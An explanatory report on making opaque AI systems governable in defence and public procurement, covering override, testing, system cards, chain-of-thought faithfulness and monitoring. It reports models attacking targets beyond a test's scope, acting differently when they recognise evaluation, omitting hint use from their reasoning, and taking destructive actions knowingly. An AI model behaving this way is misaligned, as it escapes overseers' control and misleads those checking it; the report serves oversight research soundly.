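# Governability requirements for opaque AI systems in defence and public procurement

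## What does it mean for an AI system to be governable?

An AI system is governable when the people responsible for it can understand its behaviour well enough to judge it, and can override it or switch it off. The term comes from United States defence policy. An advisory board proposed it in 2019 as one of five principles for military AI, and NATO and others have since adopted the same principle or a similar one. Governability matters especially to organisations that buy AI instead of building it. If a ministry discovers after delivery that only the supplier can halt a system, or that none of its own staff know where the system tends to fail, it has few cheap ways to fix the problem.

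Suppose a defence ministry buys a tool that searches satellite and drone pictures for vehicles. The tool draws a box round each suspected vehicle, attaches a confidence score and puts the picture in a queue for an analyst, who decides whether to report it. At a minimum, the ministry needs to know what kinds of picture the supplier used to build and test the tool, how often the tool misses a vehicle or marks something that isn't one, and whether those rates still hold in the region where the analysts now work. The analyst must also be able to delete a single wrong box, her supervisor must be able to take the whole tool out of the queue, and somebody must be able to recall wrong flags that have already gone to another unit.

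### Models, language models and agents

*AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 proposal, defines AI broadly as any information-processing technique that performs a goal-oriented task, including the rule-based software that the US Department of Defense has used for decades. The Board, an independent committee that advises the Department, also distinguished AI from autonomy, since some autonomous systems contain no AI and many AI systems, such as the imagery tool, take no action of their own.

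The imagery tool is a machine-learning model. Its engineers gave a program many labelled pictures and ran a procedure that adjusted the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers matched the labels. Those numbers are the model. The engineers did not write rules for what a lorry looks like, and nobody can simply read such a rule off the numbers.

A language model is a machine-learning model trained on text. It produces an answer by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and the same model may draft a memo, summarise a report or write code. An agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that works through a task in steps. It runs a search, opens a file or sends a message, then uses the result to choose the next action. This matters for override because, unlike a wrong box, which stays in a queue until an analyst looks at it, an agent's wrong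 step may take effect before anyone looks, and several further steps may already depend on it.

### Understanding and override

What counts as understanding, the first of the two abilities, depends on what it is for. The analyst's supervisor needs to know when to distrust the model's boxes, not which of its numbers produced a given box. Much of that knowledge concerns the operating envelope, the stated conditions and tasks for which the system has been tested and the buyer may use it. If the supplier tested the tool only on summer pictures of open desert, a forest under snow lies outside the envelope, and she has little reason to trust a high confidence score on a picture of one.

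Override, the other ability, is any action by a person or an automatic safeguard that replaces, blocks, reverses or ends what a system is doing. It has three parts, which come in order.

A person or an automated check must first detect the fault. Suppose the tool starts missing vehicles with white camouflage after the first snowfall. An analyst who sees only flagged pictures will not notice, because pictures of the missed vehicles never reach her. To detect the fault, the ministry would have to check a sample of the unflagged pictures or install a runtime monitor, a separate component that tracks a running system and triggers a safe response when the system crosses a limit. Here the monitor might respond when the number of flags per thousand pictures drops far below its usual range.

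Someone must then decide whether to act. The analyst may suspect a fault but lack the authority to do anything about it, and her commander may reasonably prefer a degraded tool to no tool. With an automatic safeguard, engineers made this decision in advance when they set the limit.

The last element is the act itself, which US policy describes with two terms, disengaging and deactivating. The principle that contains them defines neither. A workable reading is that disengaging removes the system from the task, though it may keep running (the tool still draws boxes, but they no longer reach the queue), while deactivating shuts it down. The choice matters for an agent halfway through a job, because a sudden shutdown can leave the job in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it would.

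Any one of these parts can fail while the others work. A stop button does not help an analyst who cannot tell that anything is wrong. The two abilities therefore depend on each other, because detecting a fault and deciding what to do about it both require understanding, and only the final step of carrying out that decision relies on the controls.

### From the 2019 proposal to the 2020 principles

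The Board studied the issue for 15 months, consulted more than 100 experts, and proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department adopted these five principles in February 2020 for both combat and non-combat systems. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* printed the adopted text and called it "just about identical" to the proposal. The small changes to the wording of the "governable" principle made a rather larger difference to its meaning.

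| | Board's proposal, 2019 | Department's principle, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How it stops | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| What calls for a stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

The Board's wording allowed a designer to provide either a human stop or an automated one. The Department's wording forbids neither, but it no longer makes clear that either one is enough. It also leaves unclear who must have the ability. Read literally, the sentence could give it to the AI system itself or to the Department. In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took it to mean that the system's operator must have it, which is a sensible reading, but the principle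 does not mention an operator. A supplier could claim to meet the principle with a tool that shuts itself down at a preset limit but gives the analyst no control, or with one that has a manual switch but no monitoring.

For the imagery tool the gap is tolerable, since an analyst has time to look. It matters more where machines act faster than people can. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board worried that AI systems could interact with an adversary's systems and escalate a crisis before decision makers could work out how to step back. The Board modelled its remedy on the stock market's "circuit breaker", which halts trading when a price reaches a preset threshold. It suggested that military equivalents might include limiting the force a system may use, requiring layers of authorisation, or separating AI cyber systems from one another. That concern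 would explain why the 2019 text included both "automated" and "escalatory". The Department removed both words, and GovCIO Media reported no reason. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security agencies, instead uses "steerable, and controllable".

The principle of governability, in either version, is almost entirely about override. The requirement that the people in charge understand the system falls under "traceable". The Board had asked that "technical experts" have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its methods of operation. The Department changed "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", which can include the analyst and her supervisor as well as the engineers. Governability in the full sense, which requires both override and understanding, therefore spans two of the Department's five principles. Because the two requirements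 are separate, a programme office could satisfy "governable" by providing an off switch and "traceable" by filing documents, without ever checking that the person responsible for the switch has understood the documents.

The Defense Innovation Board proposed records of where training data came from and how people collected it, logs of who used a system and for what purpose, reviews after each deployment, and regular testing with hypothetical cases to look for bias or brittleness. All of this helps a buyer judge a system, and a supplier can provide all of it for a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The Board recognised this "black box" problem, in which humans cannot understand how an AI system reaches a particular conclusion. It raised the problem in a recommendation for further research, but its principles do not require a solution.

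### Governability and its neighbours

CSET recommended that the Department drop "governable" and use the vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then drafting a framework for managing AI risk. NIST's "safe" would cover the ability to deactivate an errant system, and "accuracy" would cover the demand that a system fulfil its intended function. CSET reasoned that engineers who write contract requirements need terms that each express one idea, and "governable" expresses at least two. The complaint is fair, but safety is a broad property. A supplier might try to demonstrate it with a low rate of harmful failures, and a buyer also needs to know what happens after one occurs. Breaking governability into named parts gives engineers the separate terms they need and still covers what happens after a failure.

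It also helps to hold governability apart from four properties that people often run together with it.

The Department's reliability principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses across a system's whole life. The vehicle-spotting tool could pass every such test and be reliable, yet still be ungovernable if its supplier had connected it directly to the map that commanders see, with no way to remove a flag. This may go unnoticed for years, until something goes wrong.

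Explainability is about how a system works inside. CSET, following NIST, distinguished it from interpretability. An explanation represents the mechanism behind an output, while an interpretation conveys what the output means to the user. A scoring formula that fits on one page is highly explainable, but an agency that relies on it cannot govern it if it runs on a contractor's server and only the contractor can suspend it. A large neural network can be opaque and still be governable to a useful degree if thorough testing has shown where it fails and the agency's staff can take it out of service.

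A system can have an accountable owner who lacks the means to govern it. The ministry might make an officer answerable for every report that relies on the tool's flags, but give her no error rates and no control over the queue. She would then take the blame for faults she could not see or stop. The US wording on responsibility also narrowed between the two versions. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI systems, but the Department left out outcomes.

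In the debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" generally means that a person should exercise real judgement over a use of force. The US definition of an autonomous weapon system, which the Defense Innovation Board quoted from Directive 3000.09, includes existing weapons that an operator can override but that select and engage targets without further human input once activated. Such a weapon is governable if the operator understands it well and can stop it in time, but many would say that no one has meaningful control over each engagement. The United States has preferred to speak of "appropriate" levels of human judgement. Its delegation told a 2016 meeting on autonomous weapons, in a statement that the Defense Innovation Board reproduced, that the right level varies with the weapon's function, its surroundings and the risk, so no single standard fits every case.

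### Which documents name governability

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives some indication of how widely governments have taken up the idea of governability. It compares nine national and international documents and marks which principles each one refers to.

| Document | Year | Refers to governability |
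|---|---|---|
| France, report of the defence ministry's AI task force | 2019 | No |
| United States, Department of Defense ethical principles | 2020 | Yes |
| European Parliament, resolution on AI and international law | 2021 | Yes |
| United Kingdom, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | 2022 | No |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 2023 | Yes |
| NATO, revised AI strategy | 2024 | Yes |
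| Blueprint for Action, summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | 2024 | No |
| Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems | 2025 | No |
| Japan, defence ministry guideline for AI-equipped systems | 2025 | No |

Governability appears in only four of the nine documents. It ranks sixth of the seven principles in SIPRI's table, which lists them from most to least common, while traceability and understanding rank second. Governments have more often promised that their people will understand a system than that someone can stop it.

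Liivoja's independent comparison (2025), *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, supports part of this. He covered five of the same sources (the American, British and NATO principles, the Political Declaration and the REAIM blueprint) and reached the same result on each, although he used NATO's original 2021 strategy. He also found no such principle in Singapore's list or in the guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that a group of government experts drew up under a United Nations convention. His label for the principle in the Political Declaration, which the United States sponsored and roughly 60 states have endorsed, is "ability to respond", so a document can include the idea without using the word.

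A government marked "no" in the table may still require that people be able to stop an AI system, but list that requirement under a principle other than governability. Documents differ in what they include under reliability and governability. Goussac and Boulanin's summary of reliability includes safeguards that allow people to disengage a system. Their summary of governability covers explicit, well-defined uses, which the American text places under "reliable", and mechanisms to avoid unintended behaviour.

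### Where governability enters a purchase

Principles bind a supplier only when a buyer turns them into something the supplier must deliver. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military procurement cycle into six phases, and a buyer would face a different question about the imagery tool in each.

1. In the assessment of operational requirements, the ministry asks whether it needs the tool at all, and whether more analysts or simpler software would do.
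2. In the specification of technical requirements, it writes down what the tool must do and, if it has thought about governability, who must be able to stop the tool and how quickly.
3. It then explores supplier options and solicits tenders, so that companies can say what they would offer against those requirements.
4. During evaluation, negotiation and selection, it compares the offers and tests the suppliers' claims as far as it is able.
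5. Contract and delivery management includes the acceptance test, the agreed test that a delivered system must pass before the buyer accepts it.
6. In the review, the ministry looks at how the tool has performed and what should change.

The early phases matter more than they seem to. Goussac and Boulanin point out that buyers and suppliers often settle a system's oversight mechanisms, and how people will interact with it, during the purchase. If the buyer leaves a stop function out of the specification, bidders have no reason to price one, and adding it later means reopening the design.

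For software, the phases often overlap and repeat. The F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to go from concept to first delivery, while AI companies' product cycles last weeks or months. Some sell "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps updating the model after delivery. The ministry may then accept one version of the imagery tool in March and by June be running another with different blind spots.

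Checking a system against its requirements is called testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits the buyer's intended use. Engineers developed these methods over decades, largely on hardware that gives the same output for the same input and conditions, and the methods fit machine learning poorly. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system will behave as specified, are hard to apply to machine-learning models, so testers rely on simulations and field trials. Goussac and Boulanin write that these give only a "partial picture" of how a system performs and how it might fail. Opacity makes TEVV harder still. If the imagery tool misses a column of vehicles and nobody can explain how it reached that result, its engineers may struggle to find where the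 failure began, and the ministry will not know which other pictures it may have misread.

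## What makes an AI system's reasoning opaque, and what can a buyer learn about it?

An AI system's reasoning is opaque to a buyer who cannot inspect the steps from input to output, or who can inspect them but not interpret them. If the supplier of the imagery tool keeps its design secret, the ministry can negotiate access to it. But even with all of the tool's internal numbers, the ministry's engineers may still be unable to tell why it missed a column of lorries, and the supplier would have nothing more to disclose.

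### Where the opacity comes from

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a reader's lack of technical expertise, and the scale and mathematics of the models. Buyers now face a fourth form, because some language models can do part of their reasoning in internal states without writing any text.

A contract can remove most secrecy, and even a small disclosure can help. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that the COMPAS score takes no account of the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. One line of documentation could have informed judges of the omission.

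Suppliers of language models also tend to withhold the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, an online digest of Anthropic's document, that model's programming interface leaves the text out by default and offers only a summary on request. Suppliers withhold the full text because rivals could train their own models on it, and because it may contain dangerous information that the answer omits. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore recommend that developers give raw chains of thought, and relevant details of a model's architecture, to qualified third parties such as governments and accredited researchers. Some developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A ministry whose own staff cannot get the raw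 text may still be able to name an outside evaluator to receive it.

Lack of expertise is harder to fix by contract. The ministry can require the supplier to train the ministry's staff and to write documentation for operators as well as engineers, and it can pay for independent advice. But it must still employ someone who can judge whether the answers it gets are good or evasive.

Contract terms cannot remove the opacity that comes from a large neural network's size. Publishing its numerical parameters lets outsiders study them, but does not turn them into rules that a person can read. A buyer can avoid this opacity only before the contract, when deciding whether to buy this type of model.

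A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each piece of text through a stack of layers and then writes the next piece. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the model's written chain of thought, where a person can read it. A looped transformer weakens this constraint by running the same layers several times before it writes anything, and the extra passes produce no text to read. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and by default runs them four times, which gives it an effective depth of 192 layers.

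This came under debate in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that the company had used looping in part of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

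Looping may hinder monitoring less than was feared. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave Ouro models questions with the answer planted in the prompt and told them to conceal that they had used it. A second model then looked for signs of it in the chain of thought. Doubling the loops from four to eight cut the smaller Ouro model's score on this test from 77.9% to 41.8% for logic questions, with smaller falls in science and engineering. The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. The study found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. All the models were small, so the result may not apply to a model like Astra. A contract cannot make the hidden passes readable, but it can require the supplier to disclose a looped design, give notice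 before an update introduces one, and measure its effect.

### Documentation and behavioural tests

The main public document about a large language model is its system card, in which the developer outlines the model's training and describes the tests it ran and the weaknesses it found. A card records what the supplier claimed about the model on a given date, so the buyer can hold the supplier to those claims. It is much less useful as evidence that the claims are true, because the supplier chose the tests and the settings.

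A system card can also change after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has six change-log entries for the month of its release. In one, the company corrected health-benchmark results from a misconfigured test, and in another it removed a chart comparing models. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released. A contract that refers to "the system card" without a date and a model version could therefore refer to text the buyer never read. On training data, the card offers only a few general lines about diverse and filtered datasets. A ministry that wants to know whether its imagery tool's training data included snow-covered forests has to ask for more detail.

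The reliability of an evaluation also depends on who carries it out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the AI evaluators used to produce Anthropic's results come largely from the same model family as the model they assess. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

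Behavioural testing means giving a system inputs and checking its outputs. The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, so the method works whatever makes the system opaque. It estimates how often the system fails under stated conditions, which is what a buyer most needs to know. How much a test can establish depends on the sample. If the imagery tool makes no mistakes on 300 independently chosen pictures, the ministry can be 95% confident only that the true error rate for pictures of that kind is below about 1%.

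A language model's test results can apply to a very narrow range of situations. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI published in the card, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. A buyer who tests a model with one set of instructions and deploys it with another may therefore learn very little from the test.

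A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, found that Astra's chain of thought expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and letting the model produce the next turn. Its automated monitor flagged 34 serious actions, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases. A ministry could use the same method, since it holds records of real work that the supplier has never seen.

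### Explanations added afterwards

Suppliers often offer an explanation tool with an opaque model. Some tools use feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For a picture, the scores form a saliency map that highlights the areas that influenced the result most. Other tools build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and that people can read.

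Rudin argues that if a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, the buyer could discard the original and use the surrogate. Any surrogate worth having alongside the original must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the buyer does not know which. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%.

Even a surrogate that predicts a system's outputs well can give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may use only age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. If so, the linear model described a pattern in the scores without describing how COMPAS computes them. She would call such models summaries of predictions. The distinction matters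 in practice where the law gives a person a right to an explanation.

Saliency maps have a different weakness, which is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The imagery tool could therefore highlight a lorry perfectly and still have labelled it for a bad reason.

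The maps can help find faults. If the tool highlights the border of the picture and ignores the vehicle, the ministry has learned something important and can act on it without a theory of explanation. A sensible-looking map is much less informative. Rudin warns against demonstrations that show maps only for the correct label, which hides the failure in the husky example. A buyer should ask to see maps for wrong labels too. Whether explanations help an analyst catch errors is a separate question, which experimenters have tested on users.

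### Rudin's alternative and the replies to it

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends inherently interpretable models over opaque ones. Designers restrict the form of an interpretable model so that people can follow its calculation directly, without relying on a second model's explanation, which may be wrong.

Rudin's main example is a replacement for COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS searched the data for if-then patterns and produced three rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. She reports that they predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. A longer form is also more likely to contain a typing error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the mistakes are independent, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

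Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth for structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns, though she acknowledged in 2018 that every recent review she knew of implied that interpretable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm.

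A second reply is that a company charging for each prediction cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin regards this as a major obstacle and sees policy as the only way round it. Public buyers are better placed than most to avoid it, because they can pay a supplier to develop and maintain a model instead of paying for each answer.

The argument that opaque models are more accurate is stronger for images and text. Rudin concedes that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she argues that designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Her own applications were in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables. Nobody has produced a list of rules that can draft a memo or do an agent's work. Her argument therefore covers many of the decisions that civilian agencies automate,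 such as scoring and eligibility, but few of the uses for which they buy language models. It does justify requiring any supplier of an opaque scoring tool to show that it tried an interpretable model and how much accuracy that model lost. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which repeats the case for interpretable models, says that most people who use machine learning never try to build one.

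### The chain of thought as evidence

A language model's chain of thought looks like the explanation that other opaque models lack, because it is in plain language and the model writes it before the answer. In a reasoning model, which developers train to work through problems at length, writing this text is also part of how the model reaches its answer.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, gave two reasons why reading a model's chain of thought could reveal misbehaviour. A model may need to write down its steps to finish a hard task, and it may write them down out of habit on an easier one. The first reason gives stronger assurance, but that assurance is still limited because a model could write out harmless steps and carry out the incriminating ones internally. The group also warned that a benign chain of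 thought is not strong evidence of safety on a task the model could have done without writing anything.

The paper calls the opportunity fragile. As developers rely more on training that rewards only correct answers, models' written reasoning may drift away from readable English. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, models may learn to write text that looks good but isn't an accurate record. New architectures may remove the need for written reasoning altogether. The paper asks developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

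It makes no recommendation on whether to show users the raw text, because public display could push developers to clean it up. Similarly, a ministry that penalises its supplier for every alarming phrase in a chain of thought gives the supplier a reason to train away the phrases without changing the behaviour. The ministry would do better to ask whether the supplier trains on the chain of thought at all. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card stating that it still refrains from doing so.

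### Experiments on faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a stated explanation or chain of thought reflects what actually produced the output. Researchers cannot observe the cause directly, so they usually test faithfulness by introducing a known cause.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions with added hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the study checked whether the chain of thought disclosed using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The chains of thought that didn't disclose the hint were longer than those that did, so a buyer should not treat a long explanation as a sign of a faithful one. When training led the models to exploit hints for reward, they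 mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. He counted a hint as influential only when the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, which happened in 10,276 cases across the five text-based hints. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted how often it acknowledged the hint.

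| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

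The models mentioned rule-breaking more often than social pressure. This could be a problem for a ministry that uses a language model to assess intelligence reports, because the model's input may well contain an earlier assessment or a senior officer's view, and these resemble the hints that models most often left out.

The percentages depend heavily on method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier one. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A supplier's promise of "80% faithfulness" therefore means very little unless the contract also specifies the hints, the model version and the judging method.

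Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap this large suggests that a buyer who receives only the answer loses most of the evidence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard benchmark questions with no artificial hints planted in them. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and constructs a different argument for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

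Hint tests detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Davies and Bearman describe two more. In the first, the model may need to write text to compute its answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Testers can probe this by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes as it should. In the second, the model may encode information in its exact choice of words, so rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the model perform worse. They found no leading developer that publishes results from tests for all three kinds.

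### From faithfulness to monitorability

A chain of thought can omit some of what caused a model's answer and still give a useful warning. Many researchers therefore measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually a second AI model, can infer some property of the first model's behaviour. Typical examples are whether a hint changed the answer, which theorem a proof used, and whether a coding agent cheated on its tests.

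*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out the usual score for a monitor, which multiplies the share of true cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of true cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

A buyer with access to the raw text can take simpler measurements itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a general-purpose language model to grade the text for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains). The buyer can easily repeat this grading after every update, but it cannot show that the text is faithful to the system's actual reasoning.

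### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI found in tests that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of its earlier models, mostly because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed, and it largely closed in some tests but not in two others. One of these two concerned destructive actions, and the other concerned health questions in which the patient had offered an opinion. There, the added information shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave a reason that appeared independent of that information.

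Monitors that saw only the model's actions and outputs did better on Astra than on its predecessor, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited the hint. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

OpenAI also prevented the model from writing any chain of thought and found that it could complete many more tasks this way than earlier models could. This weakens the argument from necessity. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already argued that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use) could not rely on the chain of thought until someone had established what the model can do without one.

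Astra also had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. In chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens (pieces of text) long, it followed users' instructions about form, such as avoiding certain words, in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect on monitoring is less clear. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which compares 12 models, reports that the link between such control and monitorability varies with the task. Any monitor will miss some things, particularly if a model is trying to evade it.

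OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respected security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The company has said that it will not accept further decline past some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well. It has not published that limit, so a buyer cannot enforce it.

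Other developers have reported milder versions of the problem. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but still judged the model's reasoning text legible and informative.

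A buyer cannot rank these suppliers on monitorability, because they measure it with different tasks and metrics. Davies and Bearman propose five disclosures: outside access to raw chains of thought and architecture details, a readability score, a set of faithfulness tests, the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, and how much reading the chain of thought improves monitoring over watching actions alone. No leading developer reports all five, but each has appeared in at least one developer's reports, so it is reasonable to request them. Comparisons should also control for output length, because longer outputs are often easier to monitor. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this by comparing its model with an open-weight rival at similar output lengths. For the same reason, a ministry should test a model at the reasoning setting it will use. If it accepts a model at a high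 setting and then runs it at a lower one to save money, it may lose much of the text that made the model acceptable.

### Looking at internal states

Interpretability researchers try to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, instead of relying on the text it writes. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents those numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers study what activates each feature and label it. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers then estimate which features contributed most to the output.

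The method can detect what the model's text omits. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not always put into words its awareness of being evaluated or its reasoning about how it would be graded. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. "Awareness" here is an interpretation, presumably of features that researchers associate with wrongdoing.

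Rudin's objection to surrogates partly applies here, because the autoencoder only approximates the original network. A feature's label may also fit most of the cases that activate the feature but mislead in the rest. Korbak and colleagues judged that interpretability would need further research breakthroughs before it could reliably help oversee language-model agents. A buyer can do this work itself only if it has the model's weights, and few ministries employ anyone with the skills. Other buyers depend on the supplier or on an evaluator to whom the supplier grants access. Interpretability is most useful to a buyer for suggesting what to test. If an evaluator finds a "security bypass" feature active during routine work, the ministry knows which behaviour to test next.

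### What each source can support in a contract

| Source of knowledge | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A claim that the supplier made about a named version on a named date, and a complaint if it proves false | The truth of the claim, or performance in the buyer's own conditions |
| Behavioural tests | Error rates for the version, settings, instructions and conditions tested | Performance outside the operating envelope, very rare failures, or the conduct of a model that recognises tests |
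| Post-hoc explanations | Grounds to investigate when an explanation points to an irrelevant input | The actual reason for a decision, or acceptance because the explanation looks sensible |
| An inherently interpretable model | A direct check of the rule the system applies | The accuracy of the rule on new data, or a replacement for a language model |
| Chain of thought | Grounds to investigate or stop when the text reveals a fault, and a monitorability score for one version at one setting | Proof that a clean chain of thought means sound reasoning, or that the next version will be as readable |
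| Interpretability of internal states | Leads for further tests, and support for a finding from another source | A pass or fail on its own, or a check that the buyer can repeat without access to the weights |

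## Can people override a system whose reasoning they cannot follow?

There is a short argument that they can't.

1. To override a wrong output, a person must notice that it is wrong while there is still time to act.
2. To notice this, she needs some ground for doubting the output.
3. If she cannot follow the system's reasoning, she has no such ground.
4. The override therefore exists only on paper. The button works, but she has no reason to press it on the right occasion.

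The third step is too strong. If the imagery tool labels a haystack as a lorry, the analyst can see that it is a haystack without knowing how the tool reached its answer. She may also know from test results that the tool performs badly in snow. The first step is also incomplete, because an automatic safeguard can stop a system without anyone noticing a problem. The argument therefore fails as a general proof, but each of these substitutes for understanding works only under certain conditions, and some uses of AI meet none of them.

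### Substitutes for following the reasoning

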